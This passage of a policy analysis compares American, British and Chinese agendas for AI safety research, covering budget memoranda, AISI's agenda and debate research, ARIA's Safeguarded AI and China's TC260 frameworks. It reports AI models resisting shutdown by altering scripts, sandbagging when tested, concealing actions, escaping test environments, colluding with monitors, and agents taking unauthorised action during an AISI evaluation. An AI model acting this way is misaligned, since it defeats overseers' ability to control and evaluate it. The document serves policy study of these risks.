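How much the safety topics matter to the plan is open to dispute, but they seem to be a small part of it. Interpretability, control and robustness share one of the fifteen headings in the first of the plan's three parts, according to the official outline on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page. They account for three of the plan's more than 90 recommended actions. When Kratsios testified to Congress in January 2026, he reduced the plan to three priorities, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*: removing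 barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, places the safety topics "at the heart" of the plan, which seems too generous.

### The memoranda for 2027 and 2028

In late September 2025, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the budget director, sent agency heads the next budget memorandum, warning that American dominance "is not guaranteed", as reported in Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). They complained that "woke ideology" and diversity initiatives had weighed down earlier research spending.

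Yet its instructions on technical safety research were the clearest of any budget memorandum in this period. For fiscal year 2027, the White House asked agencies to emphasise the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems. *Steerability* is how well people can direct what a system does. The memorandum also names adversarial robustness, resilience and security, and lists all of this under fundamental research, alongside new AI model designs and ways to train models on less data. Better evaluation methods are also a priority. The biosecurity section asks for methods that screen DNA by its function, which might catch dangerous sequences that don't resemble any known ones, though the memorandum doesn't connect this work with AI.

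A university laboratory seeking federal money for interpretability could therefore quote a more supportive sentence in September 2025 than in August 2023. But the memorandum for fiscal year 2028, which the same two officials signed in July 2026, contains no priority on interpretability, robustness, evaluations or any other kind of AI safety research. Lack of space can't be the reason, because this memorandum is 14 pages long and the 2023 one was four.

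In the memorandum, AI is mainly a tool for other sciences. The centrepiece is the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to fund AI models for fields such as materials and nuclear fusion, the datasets to train them, and automated laboratories. In some of these laboratories, AI systems would come up with hypotheses, run the experiments and interpret the results themselves. This requires agents that work reliably with little supervision. The safety report lists the lack of good tests for such reliability as an evidence gap, but Kratsios and Vought don't ask anyone to improve the tests.

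Kratsios and Vought explain their general approach by saying that they don't want public money "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", and they tell agencies to prefer work that industry is unlikely to do on its own. This rule is sensible, and AI companies do fund some research on interpretability and robustness. The rule is also one of the best arguments for public spending on safety, because companies have good reason to make their own products more reliable but much less reason to pay for tests that show those products to be dangerous, or for methods that competitors can use free of charge. In the memorandum, Kratsios and Vought apply the rule to scientific datasets and don't discuss whether it also covers safety.

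An official determined to fund AI safety research could still find some support for it in the memorandum. The section on mathematics includes *uncertainty quantification*, which can help a model indicate when its answer is likely to be wrong, although the memorandum presents this field as support for areas such as fusion energy and space systems. Under the memorandum, agencies should also draw up "gap maps" that compare the research they fund with the unsolved problems in their fields. The evidence gaps in the International AI Safety Report would be a good starting point for one. The agencies with the largest research budgets must also send the White House action plans by October 2026, but these cover how they run their grants and recruit scientists, not which topics to fund.

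### The security strategy and the missing plan

A month after the 2028 memorandum, some of the omitted topics reappeared in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which meets a legal requirement to explain how science will support national security. Its appendix lists 14 technology areas in which agencies should maintain American leadership. The AI entry has 12 subfields, including "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security". Another covers verifying the identity of autonomous agents, so that a bank, for example, can check whose agent is trying to move money.

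The appendix lists these topics alongside more than 80 other subfields, including lasers, brain-computer interfaces and reusable rockets, and the White House doesn't rank them. The AI subfields don't include evaluation or open-weight models. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* pointed out the second omission. Safety for open-weight models is, however, one of the Singapore Consensus's three critical groups. The White House describes the subfields as illustrations, so leaving a topic out doesn't exclude it.

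The White House also writes in the strategy that approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It wants the United States to lead so that no breakthrough takes the country by surprise. Leading may well protect Americans from a rival's invention, but it does nothing about an American system that escapes its developers' control, and it could make such an escape more likely if the developers hurry. The strategy allows for "mutual restraint" between rival countries where this serves American interests, but its examples are biological and chemical weapons and weapons in space.

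The White House almost certainly hasn't published the new strategic plan. In late June 2026, NITRD's list of publications still had the 2023 update as its latest strategic plan, and none of the science office's later announcements mentions a new one. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that the office still owed an AI plan, but it may have meant a different document, since the security strategy also promises a separate plan for each technology on its list. The 2023 update, which the present administration has set out to rewrite, is still the government's most detailed statement on AI safety research.

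### The wording compared

The table shows what each document contains on six topics. Quotation marks indicate a document's own term where it differs from the usual one. "No" means only that the topic isn't among the document's research priorities for AI. All six documents predate the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies.

| Topic | Strategic plan, May 2023 | Budget memorandum, August 2023 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Budget memorandum, September 2025 | Budget memorandum, July 2026 | Security strategy, August 2026 |
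|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Yes | "Civil rights" | Only as "ideological bias" | No | No | No |
| Interpretability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robustness | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Misuse | Yes | Only as general "AI threats" | Yes, in detail | Biosecurity, without a link to AI | No | Biological and cyber threats, mostly without a link to AI |
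| Loss of control | Yes, briefly | No | "AI control systems" | "Controllability" | No | "Control", and threats from general AI |

The entries on loss of control are uncertain because the phrases "AI control systems" and "controllability" could have a narrow or a broad meaning. In the ordinary sense, a model is controllable if it does what its operator tells it. Researchers who worry about loss of control also want to know what happens when a model works against its operator and hides the fact. The reason given in the Action Plan, that the armed forces need predictable tools, fits the ordinary sense better.

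### Was safety research dropped?

Changes in substance as well as vocabulary support the view that the government dropped AI safety as a research priority. The research priorities no longer include fairness or the 2023 plan's explicit statement that existential risk needs study. The former U.S. AI Safety Institute, renamed without the word "safety", now has the job of promoting American AI. The most recent budget memorandum also leaves out the technical safety topics.

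Others argue that the technical core survived under the names of security and reliability. They can point to the Action Plan, the September 2025 memorandum, the list in the security strategy, and CAISI, which kept testing for dangerous capabilities and agent hijacking after its name changed. The old documents also differed less from the new ones than their tone suggests. The 2023 plan already warned that doubts about safety would slow AI adoption, which is very close to the Trump administration's argument for interpretability.

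Each side is right about some topics. The government dropped fairness, at least in the 2023 plan's sense of the word. Interpretability and robustness remained recognised priorities, with the exception of the July 2026 memorandum, which the security strategy partly corrected a month later. The exception still matters because an agency preparing its 2028 request has a 14-page memorandum that emphasises AI for science, but only two lines in an appendix that mention interpretability and robustness.

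The new reasons for the research may change the research itself. Suppose a university team wins a defence grant to find out why a model misreads radar images. If the team develops a good way of looking inside the model, people concerned about loss of control may be able to use it to check whether a model recognises safety tests. But the team will judge its method by how well it explains mistakes about radar, and the grant won't pay for testing whether the method also works on a model that conceals what it can do. A focus on security also favours work on outside attackers, such as those who hijack agents, over work on models that misbehave without any attacker. CAISI's study of agents that cheat on tests shows that work on such models can continue under the new priorities, although the study fits none of the centre's five focus areas particularly well.

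The missing strategic plan would be better evidence than any of these documents. The White House has promised in writing to prioritise interpretability, control and robustness, and readers could easily check the published text against that promise.

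## British agendas: the AI Security Institute and the ARIA agency

The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes Britain's main agenda for AI safety research and carries out much of it. It has recruited over 100 technical staff, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. They test models, study ways to make them safer and run grant programmes for outside researchers. The institute can assign a topic to its own staff, whereas a White House memorandum can only guide other agencies' budget requests.

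Under this arrangement, staff who test models find out which methods are failing and can change the agenda to match, but they may also favour ideas they already work on. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and other researchers proposed a method called *debate* in 2018, and it now features heavily in the list of alignment problems that the institute wants others to solve. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that this emphasis reflects what the institute's own teams have worked on, and warns applicants not to assume that the problems described in more detail are more important. An academic with a rival idea might still wonder whether the staff would judge it as confidently as a proposal on debate.

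### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute's agenda has eleven topics: six areas of risk, two on measurement in general, and three on solutions. The institute states a problem and lists planned studies for each topic except dual-use science, which is too sensitive to describe in public.

| Topic | Problem | One planned study |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI may make cyberattacks more frequent and more sophisticated | Compare novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet |
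| Dual-use science | Models that are good at science may also help people misuse it | Withheld |
| Criminal misuse | Nobody knows which crimes AI will help most | Test models that produce sound, images or video for scams |
| Autonomous systems | AI systems may become able to cause catastrophes on their own | Measure how often models try to get round restrictions |
| Societal resilience | Nobody knows how well Britain would cope with widespread use of AI | Track overreliance on AI |
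| Human influence | AI systems may manipulate people, openly or subtly | Find out whether AI advice on health or careers leaves people better off |
| Science of evaluations | Testers lack agreed methods and mature tools | Predict a new model's abilities before testing it |
| Capabilities post-training | Ordinary tests may miss what a model can do | Get the best possible performance out of open-weight models |
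| Safeguards | Attackers will try to misuse AI systems or disrupt them | Look for workable protections for open-weight models |
| Control | Current alignment methods offer no guarantees | Study how well human reviewers catch harmful actions |
| Alignment | No known method reliably stops a sufficiently capable system from evading safeguards | Find ways to train honest systems |

The two measurement topics matter for all the others. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated tests for hacking alone. These tests are quick but often fail to show the full extent of a model's abilities, so experts in hacking and AI also question models by hand and record how much human help they need to finish a task. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the usual limit on computing power during tests changed how capable AI agents appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. Two governments that set different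 limits could therefore disagree about how dangerous the same model is.

Another difficulty is that tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 uses, a test with 1,000 runs would miss it about 90% of the time. The institute wants better ways to find such behaviour than repeating the same test.

The institute's control research focuses on AI systems that companies use internally, which may have access to sensitive code. The researchers build imitations of company systems and test precautions on them. The results can support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. One weak point in such an argument is the assumption that the precautions will work as well in real use as in the tests.

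The institute expects control methods to become unreliable as AI systems grow more capable, so its alignment team has started with honesty. Researchers could use honest systems to help with the rest of the alignment problem. The team recognises that honesty isn't enough, since an AI system doing research could be honest but wrong.

The May 2025 text is still the latest full agenda, although in October 2026 AISI published a shorter statement on the technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need. AISI also rewrote the list of priority areas for one grant programme to match the agenda more closely.

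The institute does its own research, so some of its plans can be compared with later results. It planned to study whether leaving dangerous material out of training data could protect open-weight models. In October 2026 it reported that this worked on protein models, but that further training might undo the protection. It also planned more realistic hacking tests, and later tested seven language models on two simulated networks. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. The institute published an incident report and tightened the security of its test systems. More realistic tests are more informative, but they may also make agents harder to contain.

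### What the new name changed

The government renamed the institute three months before the agenda came out. In October 2024, AISI had described its mission as developing "an empirical understanding of frontier AI safety". techUK reports that the refined mission is to understand the most serious risks and give policymakers the evidence to keep the country safe as AI develops.

The institute's research topics changed little when it was renamed in February 2025. In May 2024 it was already testing models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, as well as AI agents and safeguards, and all of this work continued. Work on loss of control also continued, and AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists it among the risks the institute was tackling in March 2025.

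Crime is the clearest addition. The May 2024 tests didn't cover it, but the agenda makes it a separate area of risk, with the Home Office as a partner. Societal resilience is also a new research activity for 2025, although the institute had offered grants on a similar subject in autumn 2024. The six areas of risk don't include bias or discrimination, which the May 2024 tests didn't cover either.

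Work on alignment grew after the institute changed its name, even though alignment sounds the least like ordinary national security of all its topics. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk from April 2025, a member of the alignment team described the team as new, and the institute launched the Alignment Project later that year. The new name may have had nothing to do with this growth. The American institute's new focus areas, by contrast, include persuading other countries to adopt American AI. The British agenda includes some enthusiasm about economic growth, but no research topic on promoting British AI.

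### The Alignment Project's problem list

The Alignment Project is closed to applications. AISI thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but it expects to offer other academic grants.

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, from the AI Security Institute, is unusual in sorting its problems by academic discipline. Its eleven areas are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training and elicitation, and control. An economist can go straight to the economics problems without first learning how AI safety researchers divide up their field.

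The alignment team finds these problems by sketching a safety case for a method and looking for the steps that lack evidence. In *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the team says it expects to turn many of these gaps into well-defined questions within existing fields. It also deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. This should make additional funding more likely, because popular topics can often find money elsewhere, although some topics are neglected because they aren't promising.

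One problem in AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from a result about employment contracts. If an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do, paying the worker a fixed share of the output can be best. But the proof assumes that the worker can't do severe damage, for example through sabotage, which is an unsafe assumption for an AI agent. The institute wants to know what arrangement would be best without that assumption. Another problem is how to stop AI systems from colluding when one is supposed to monitor the other.

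AISI's *Cognitive Science* deals with mistakes by the people who judge AI systems during training. Shared mistakes don't cancel out the way random ones tend to. If most judges prefer confident answers, for example, training may make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate. AISI's *Learning Theory* covers models that do well in training but act unsafely in a different setting.

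### A problem from the list: judging work that nobody can check

*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise work that people can't easily judge. For example, an AI system might tell a company that a million lines of software contain no serious security flaw. The company would like to reward the answer in training if it is correct, but nobody has time to read all the code to check.

The problem is urgent because many developers hope to use AI systems to do alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that an error in such research could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices, and that human approval doesn't show that the work is correct.

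*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes one proposed solution, debate, in which a second AI system could point out flaws in the first one's output. If the second system identifies a flaw at line 48,210, a human judge needs to read only a few lines. Training rewards the system that wins the debate. Honest answers should win if flaws are easier to expose than to hide.

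Some flaws are very hard to locate. Suppose a system falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Its opponent can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The first system then divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but to identify it the opponent might have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. In this case the judge could just run the quick test, but an argument that a new AI model is safe might also have a huge number of steps and no quick test.

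According to the AI Security Institute, a dishonest system can produce what researchers call an *obfuscated argument* in polynomial time, while an honest system would need exponential time to refute it. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a polynomial such as *n*² gives 10,000 steps, while the exponential 2ⁿ gives about 10³⁰.

In a newer form of debate, the second system estimates how likely each claim is to be true, rather than having to find the error. If it puts the chance of a factor at one in a million for each of the million ranges, the expected number of factors is one, so the judge has good reason to doubt that the number is prime. But if the estimate were one in a billion, the expected number would be 0.001, and the false claim that the number is prime would look almost certain. A judge who reads a single step can't tell these two estimates apart. The mathematical guarantee for this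 form of debate therefore requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

Several independent pieces of evidence make an argument more stable, because a mistake about one of them matters less. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe, and that a safe model is three times as likely as an unsafe one to get a good result on a certain kind of test. Five independent good results multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the probability to 99.6%. But if all five tests rely on the same faulty data, they may be worth no more than one, which would raise the probability to only 75%. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one reason debate may fail is that existing methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

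The Alignment Project's list therefore includes the problem of telling when evidence is independent. A useful result could be a practical test for independence in one field, such as engineering, or a proof that debate still works under a weaker condition. A proof that debate can't work in certain cases would also help, because developers would know not to rely on it there. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes such impossibility results among its aims. Even a proof that debate works would leave the problem of human bias, since the system that best exploits the judge's mistakes might win.

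### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funder of ambitious research. Researchers in its Safeguarded AI programme would check an AI system's output mathematically rather than try to show that the system is honest. The original reason, given in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that current techniques for reducing the risks of advanced AI can't be relied on and few researchers had worked on numerical safety guarantees.

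An AI system that manages a power grid illustrates the original thesis, from early 2024. Engineers write a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the grid responds to changes in supply and demand. They also write a *specification*, a precise statement of what is acceptable, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. The AI system must then provide a plan and a *proof certificate*, which is evidence that the plan meets the specification in the world model. A simpler program, the "gatekeeper", checks the certificate and blocks the plan if the check fails. The operators therefore have to trust the gatekeeper but not the AI system.

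This is only practical if certificates are easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller halves *x*, the grid's deviation from its target, every second. The quantity *V* = *x*² then falls to a quarter each second, so the deviation never grows. One line of algebra proves this for every starting point, while a simulation would cover only the ones tested. For a real grid, *V* would be far more complicated, but an AI system could search for it and a small program could check the result.

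The programme originally had three technical areas. The first, called scaffolding, would produce the languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates. The second would train specialised AI systems to use these tools, and the third would apply them to real problems.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main part of the second area. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the most advanced models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and he would probably have rejected every application. ARIA tries to fund only work that is unlikely to happen without it, and this is a rare case of a public funder cancelling part of its own programme under such a rule. ARIA moved £18 million to the tools.

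Politics was another reason for the change. The original plan was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. She has turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

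The programme now has two technical areas. The first covers tools, including mathematical theory, software that many AI agents can use at once, and ways for people to direct and check the agents' work. It also funds research on how the people affected should help decide which risks are acceptable. The second covers applications. Dalrymple's favourite early example was a firewall mathematically proven to be secure, which could protect water systems and power grids that now communicate over the internet. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight newer projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

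An earlier American military programme provides some evidence that this can work. Software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. The proofs took a great deal of work, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work.

The main objection to the thesis is that a proof about a model may not hold in the real world. If the engineers' model leaves out the fact that transformers overheat in a heatwave, the gatekeeper could approve a plan that causes a blackout. The specification can also be wrong. If it limits the number of blackouts but ignores who suffers them, it might allow the system to cut off the same district every time. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions".

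She replies that people should concentrate on auditing those parts, with tools that look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Engineers can also monitor the real system, compare it with the model and switch to a backup controller if the two diverge. These are sensible precautions, but auditors may miss what the engineers missed, and a monitor may raise the alarm too late. Her reply is more convincing for software, because a program follows rules that people wrote down, while a power grid also depends on the weather.

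The move to cybersecurity therefore makes the thesis easier to defend but less ambitious. Nobody knows, for example, how to write a formal specification for harmless advice from a chatbot. The programme also does not entirely avoid the alignment problem. Ammann writes that how much AI can help researchers still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are, and ARIA helps fund the Alignment Project.

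## Chinese government frameworks and plans

China divides the work of planning and doing AI safety research among more bodies than Britain, where the institute that writes the main research agenda also does much of the research. The Chinese Communist Party and the central government set broad goals, a standards committee describes the risks, and ministries, grant funders and laboratories choose the projects. The most detailed official account of AI risks therefore comes from the standards committee rather than the grant funders.

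### Who sets research directions

The Five-Year Plans, which cover the whole economy, have the most authority. They shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. Some of the wording comes from the party leadership. The latest plan's passage on monitoring risks, for example, closely follows Xi Jinping's remarks on AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025.

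Ministries turn these goals into programmes. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the main economic planner, and its responsibilities include data policy and computing infrastructure. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs national research programmes, while the National Natural Science Foundation awards grants for basic research. State-backed institutions also do their own research, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

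The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI services and censors the internet. It guides the AI risk work of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 wrote the latest version of its AI Safety Governance Framework with one of the CAC's technical centres, a cyberspace research academy, and other institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. Because the CAC is a censor, the framework probably covers what chatbots say about politics.

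### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and security means protection from attackers, though the line between them is blurry. TC260's English name describes it as a committee "on Cybersecurity", while its framework is called the "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English, but both Chinese names use *anquan*.

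Translators differ in how they render 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Ding used a slash in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, shows that the organisers of a set of Chinese industry pledges chose "Security and Safety" for the English title. TC260 prefers "safety", which can make its framework sound closer to Western work on alignment than it is.

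The word *anquan* is broad enough to cover trade restrictions. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists certain countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software as one of the *anquan* risks inherent in AI. An English speaker might call this a threat to economic security but would be unlikely to call it an AI safety problem.

The usual Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so a reader who counts mentions of "AI safety" in translated Chinese plans will overestimate how much safety research they call for. Translating every mention as "security" leads to an underestimate, because some passages are about models that deceive their testers. The only reliable method is to check which risks each passage describes. The same ambiguity would make it hard to convey in Chinese that the British AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute.

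### Three versions of the framework

*AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, which TC260 published on 9 September 2024, states that its purpose is to carry out a Chinese government proposal for international AI rules. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 followed in September 2025 and September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week.

None of them is binding. However, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects that regulators may use version 3.0 as a guide when they oversee AI products (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, China Daily, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, likewise suggests that version 2.0 may preview technical standards and perhaps regulations.

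| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent risks and application risks | Adds derivative risks | The same three classes, with new entries for agents and robots |
| Technical measures | General measures for models, data and uses | More detail, and a scheme for grading risks | Measures for each class, and a separate risk framework for agents |
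| Loss of control | A possible future scenario | A sharper scenario, and a principle about preventing it | The principle, and examples of behaviour that models have already shown |

Inherent risks are faults in the AI itself, such as a model inventing a court case. Application risks come from how people use AI, for example to write fraudulent emails. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, such as job losses. Version 1.0 touched on some of these effects, but version 2.0 put them in a separate category.

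Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In the current version, the grade depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A model that writes menus for one restaurant would get a low grade, while the same model controlling valves in every chemical plant in a province would get a much higher one. TC260 leaves each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme. The grades are more useful to inspectors than to research funders, because they show where a failure would do the most harm but not which open questions scientists should study.

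### The technical measures

Many of the measures in version 1.0 are ones any government might ask for, such as making AI systems easier to explain and more robust. TC260 also makes a more specific request, that developers keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets. Britain's AI Security Institute later tested the same approach on protein models.

Version 3.0 has much more about agents, including a framework in its appendix. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the framework says organisations should give each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk operations, and organisations should cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it. For example, an agent that handles a company's invoices could read them and prepare payments, but a manager would have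 to approve any large transfer. The commentary compares the framework to managing an employee from hiring to departure.

These precautions are a form of control. They limit the damage whether an agent has misunderstood its task, followed a hidden instruction or started to work against its operator. But they depend on the manager noticing that a payment is wrong, so they don't solve scalable oversight.

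In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for "backdoors" in open-source components and for how well models' safeguards work. A backdoor is a concealed weakness that lets an attacker take over or change a system. His list is closer to a research request than most of what officials have said about the framework. The tests for contaminated data and backdoors mainly concern outside attackers, while testing safeguards could help with almost any misuse.

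### Where loss of control enters

The framework has covered loss of control from the start. In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

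In Version 3.0, TC260 describes behaviour that industry has reported, whereas the two earlier scenarios were about what AI might do one day. Some models kept running when users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue their tasks. Others detected that they were in a test and did worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

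In a framework drawn up under the guidance of China's internet regulator, TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt and casts doubt on safety evaluations. Bengio and colleagues had raised the same concern about evaluation awareness in the International AI Safety Report.

Loss of control also appears in all three classes of risk. TC260 classifies deceiving testers as an inherent fault of the model. An agent deciding on its own to launch a cyberattack to complete a legitimate task is an application risk. AI escaping human control altogether is a derivative risk. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is starting to improve itself and asks whether people will still be able to predict and control the technology's direction.

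Models that deceive testers or refuse instructions are still a small part of the risks TC260 lists. Of the 17 inherent risks in version 3.0, only one covers such models, while seven concern data, such as poor labelling or unclear sources. The number of entries is a crude measure of importance, though, and TC260 describes actual cases at length for only a few risks, including this one.

TC260 is also more even-handed about open-weight models than one might expect, given how many of them Chinese companies release. It notes that users can remove or weaken these models' safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because they are hard for outsiders to audit. Both criticisms are consistent with the International AI Safety Report.

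### The Five-Year Plan, the action plans and the funding calls

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, covers the years to 2030 and mentions AI 30 times. Its safety passages are mostly about institutions. It calls for stronger security assessments and algorithm registration, and for managing risk throughout a system's life through "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", in Concordia AI's translation. The only specific dangers it gives as examples are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches".

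Concordia AI presents this as the first time AI safety has entered a Five-Year Plan, but notes that the previous plan briefly mentioned "accelerating AI safety technology innovation". That phrase was arguably closer to a research priority than the new plan's longer passages, since a government can build an early warning system without funding new science. The new plan does contain technical research goals, including more efficient ways to train models and "exploring pathways towards AGI development", but most aim to make AI more capable or more widely used.

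Other official statements from the same month were similar. The NDRC promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said AI must remain under people's control. The science minister, Yin Hejun, whose ministry would be the natural one to fund the research, only listed AI among the frontier technologies that needed more research.

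The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 contains more on research. China released it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in the same month as the American AI Action Plan. It calls on countries to assess AI risks promptly, build a system for testing them, invest more in research and development, and make AI more interpretable and transparent. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference describes the safety proposals as detailed but their implementation as unclear. Because the plan is a proposal to the world, Chinese agencies don't have to act on it as they would on a Five-Year Plan.

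A year later the NDRC and other departments published another international plan, this one for cooperation on AI development. Governing safety together is one of its eight actions, according to a July 2026 issue of 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a digest from a national engineering centre. The others include sharing data, computing power and open-source software, which will probably interest poorer countries more.

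For a university laboratory, calls for proposals matter more than any of these plans. One of the National Natural Science Foundation's main AI programmes, which began before ChatGPT came out, is on explainable and general-purpose methods for the next generation of AI. Its guidelines start from the poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy data reliance of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. The American plan of 2023 also included robustness and explainability among its safety topics.

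But the foundation also wants new methods that scientists can use in their own fields. A team could meet the programme's aims by explaining why a model predicts that a new material will conduct electricity, without studying a model that hides its abilities. American defence grants for interpretability have the same limitation.

### The research network and the Shanghai framework

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in early 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. It is a network whose members include CAICT, not an agency like the British institute. Its Chinese name, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", describes it more accurately and puts development first.

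The network has official support. In July 2025 it held a meeting on AI safety and development at the World AI Conference, where a Shanghai vice-mayor and the head of an NDRC centre spoke. Four Turing Award winners attended, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, then launched a revised set of company pledges with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. The revision added promises to guard against frontier risks and cooperate internationally. CAICT planned to follow up with tests and to get companies to disclose what they had done.

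Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their own Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in the same month. The framework is a guide for developers of the most capable models and uses "red lines" for unacceptable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. For example, a model that can help with several difficult steps in making a pathogen could cross a yellow line, and its developer would then need stronger safeguards and further tests before releasing it. The laboratory's researchers have also tested models for abilities such as self-replication, deception and collusion with other models.

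This is the Chinese document that most resembles the safety policies of Western AI companies. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security centre GCSP, describes it as requiring tests for extreme risks before release. But the document only gives advice, and neither the laboratory nor the consultancy can make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow it.

These documents carry different amounts of state authority. The Five-Year Plan is official state policy, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan is the state's official position abroad. The TC260 framework has nearly as much authority. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, attributed version 2.0 to "the Chinese government". The day after version 3.0 was released, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it as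 an example of what China was doing about AI risks (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). CnAISDA has the state's approval but can't make commitments on its behalf. The Shanghai framework represents only the two organisations that wrote it, although one of them depends on state support.

### Is frontier risk a research priority?

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China and other countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The translation is from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American campaign group, compiled the document to show that China is open to cooperation, so it leaves out less promising signals. But Xi's remark fits with what officials have done since. Two months later, TC260 published its examples of deceptive models and, in the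 same document, called for active study of shared rules on catastrophic risks. Chinese researchers have also contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

TC260 made the safety of AI agents one of six priorities for its standards in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A later report proposed eight new standards for agents. Most of the report deals with ordinary failures such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

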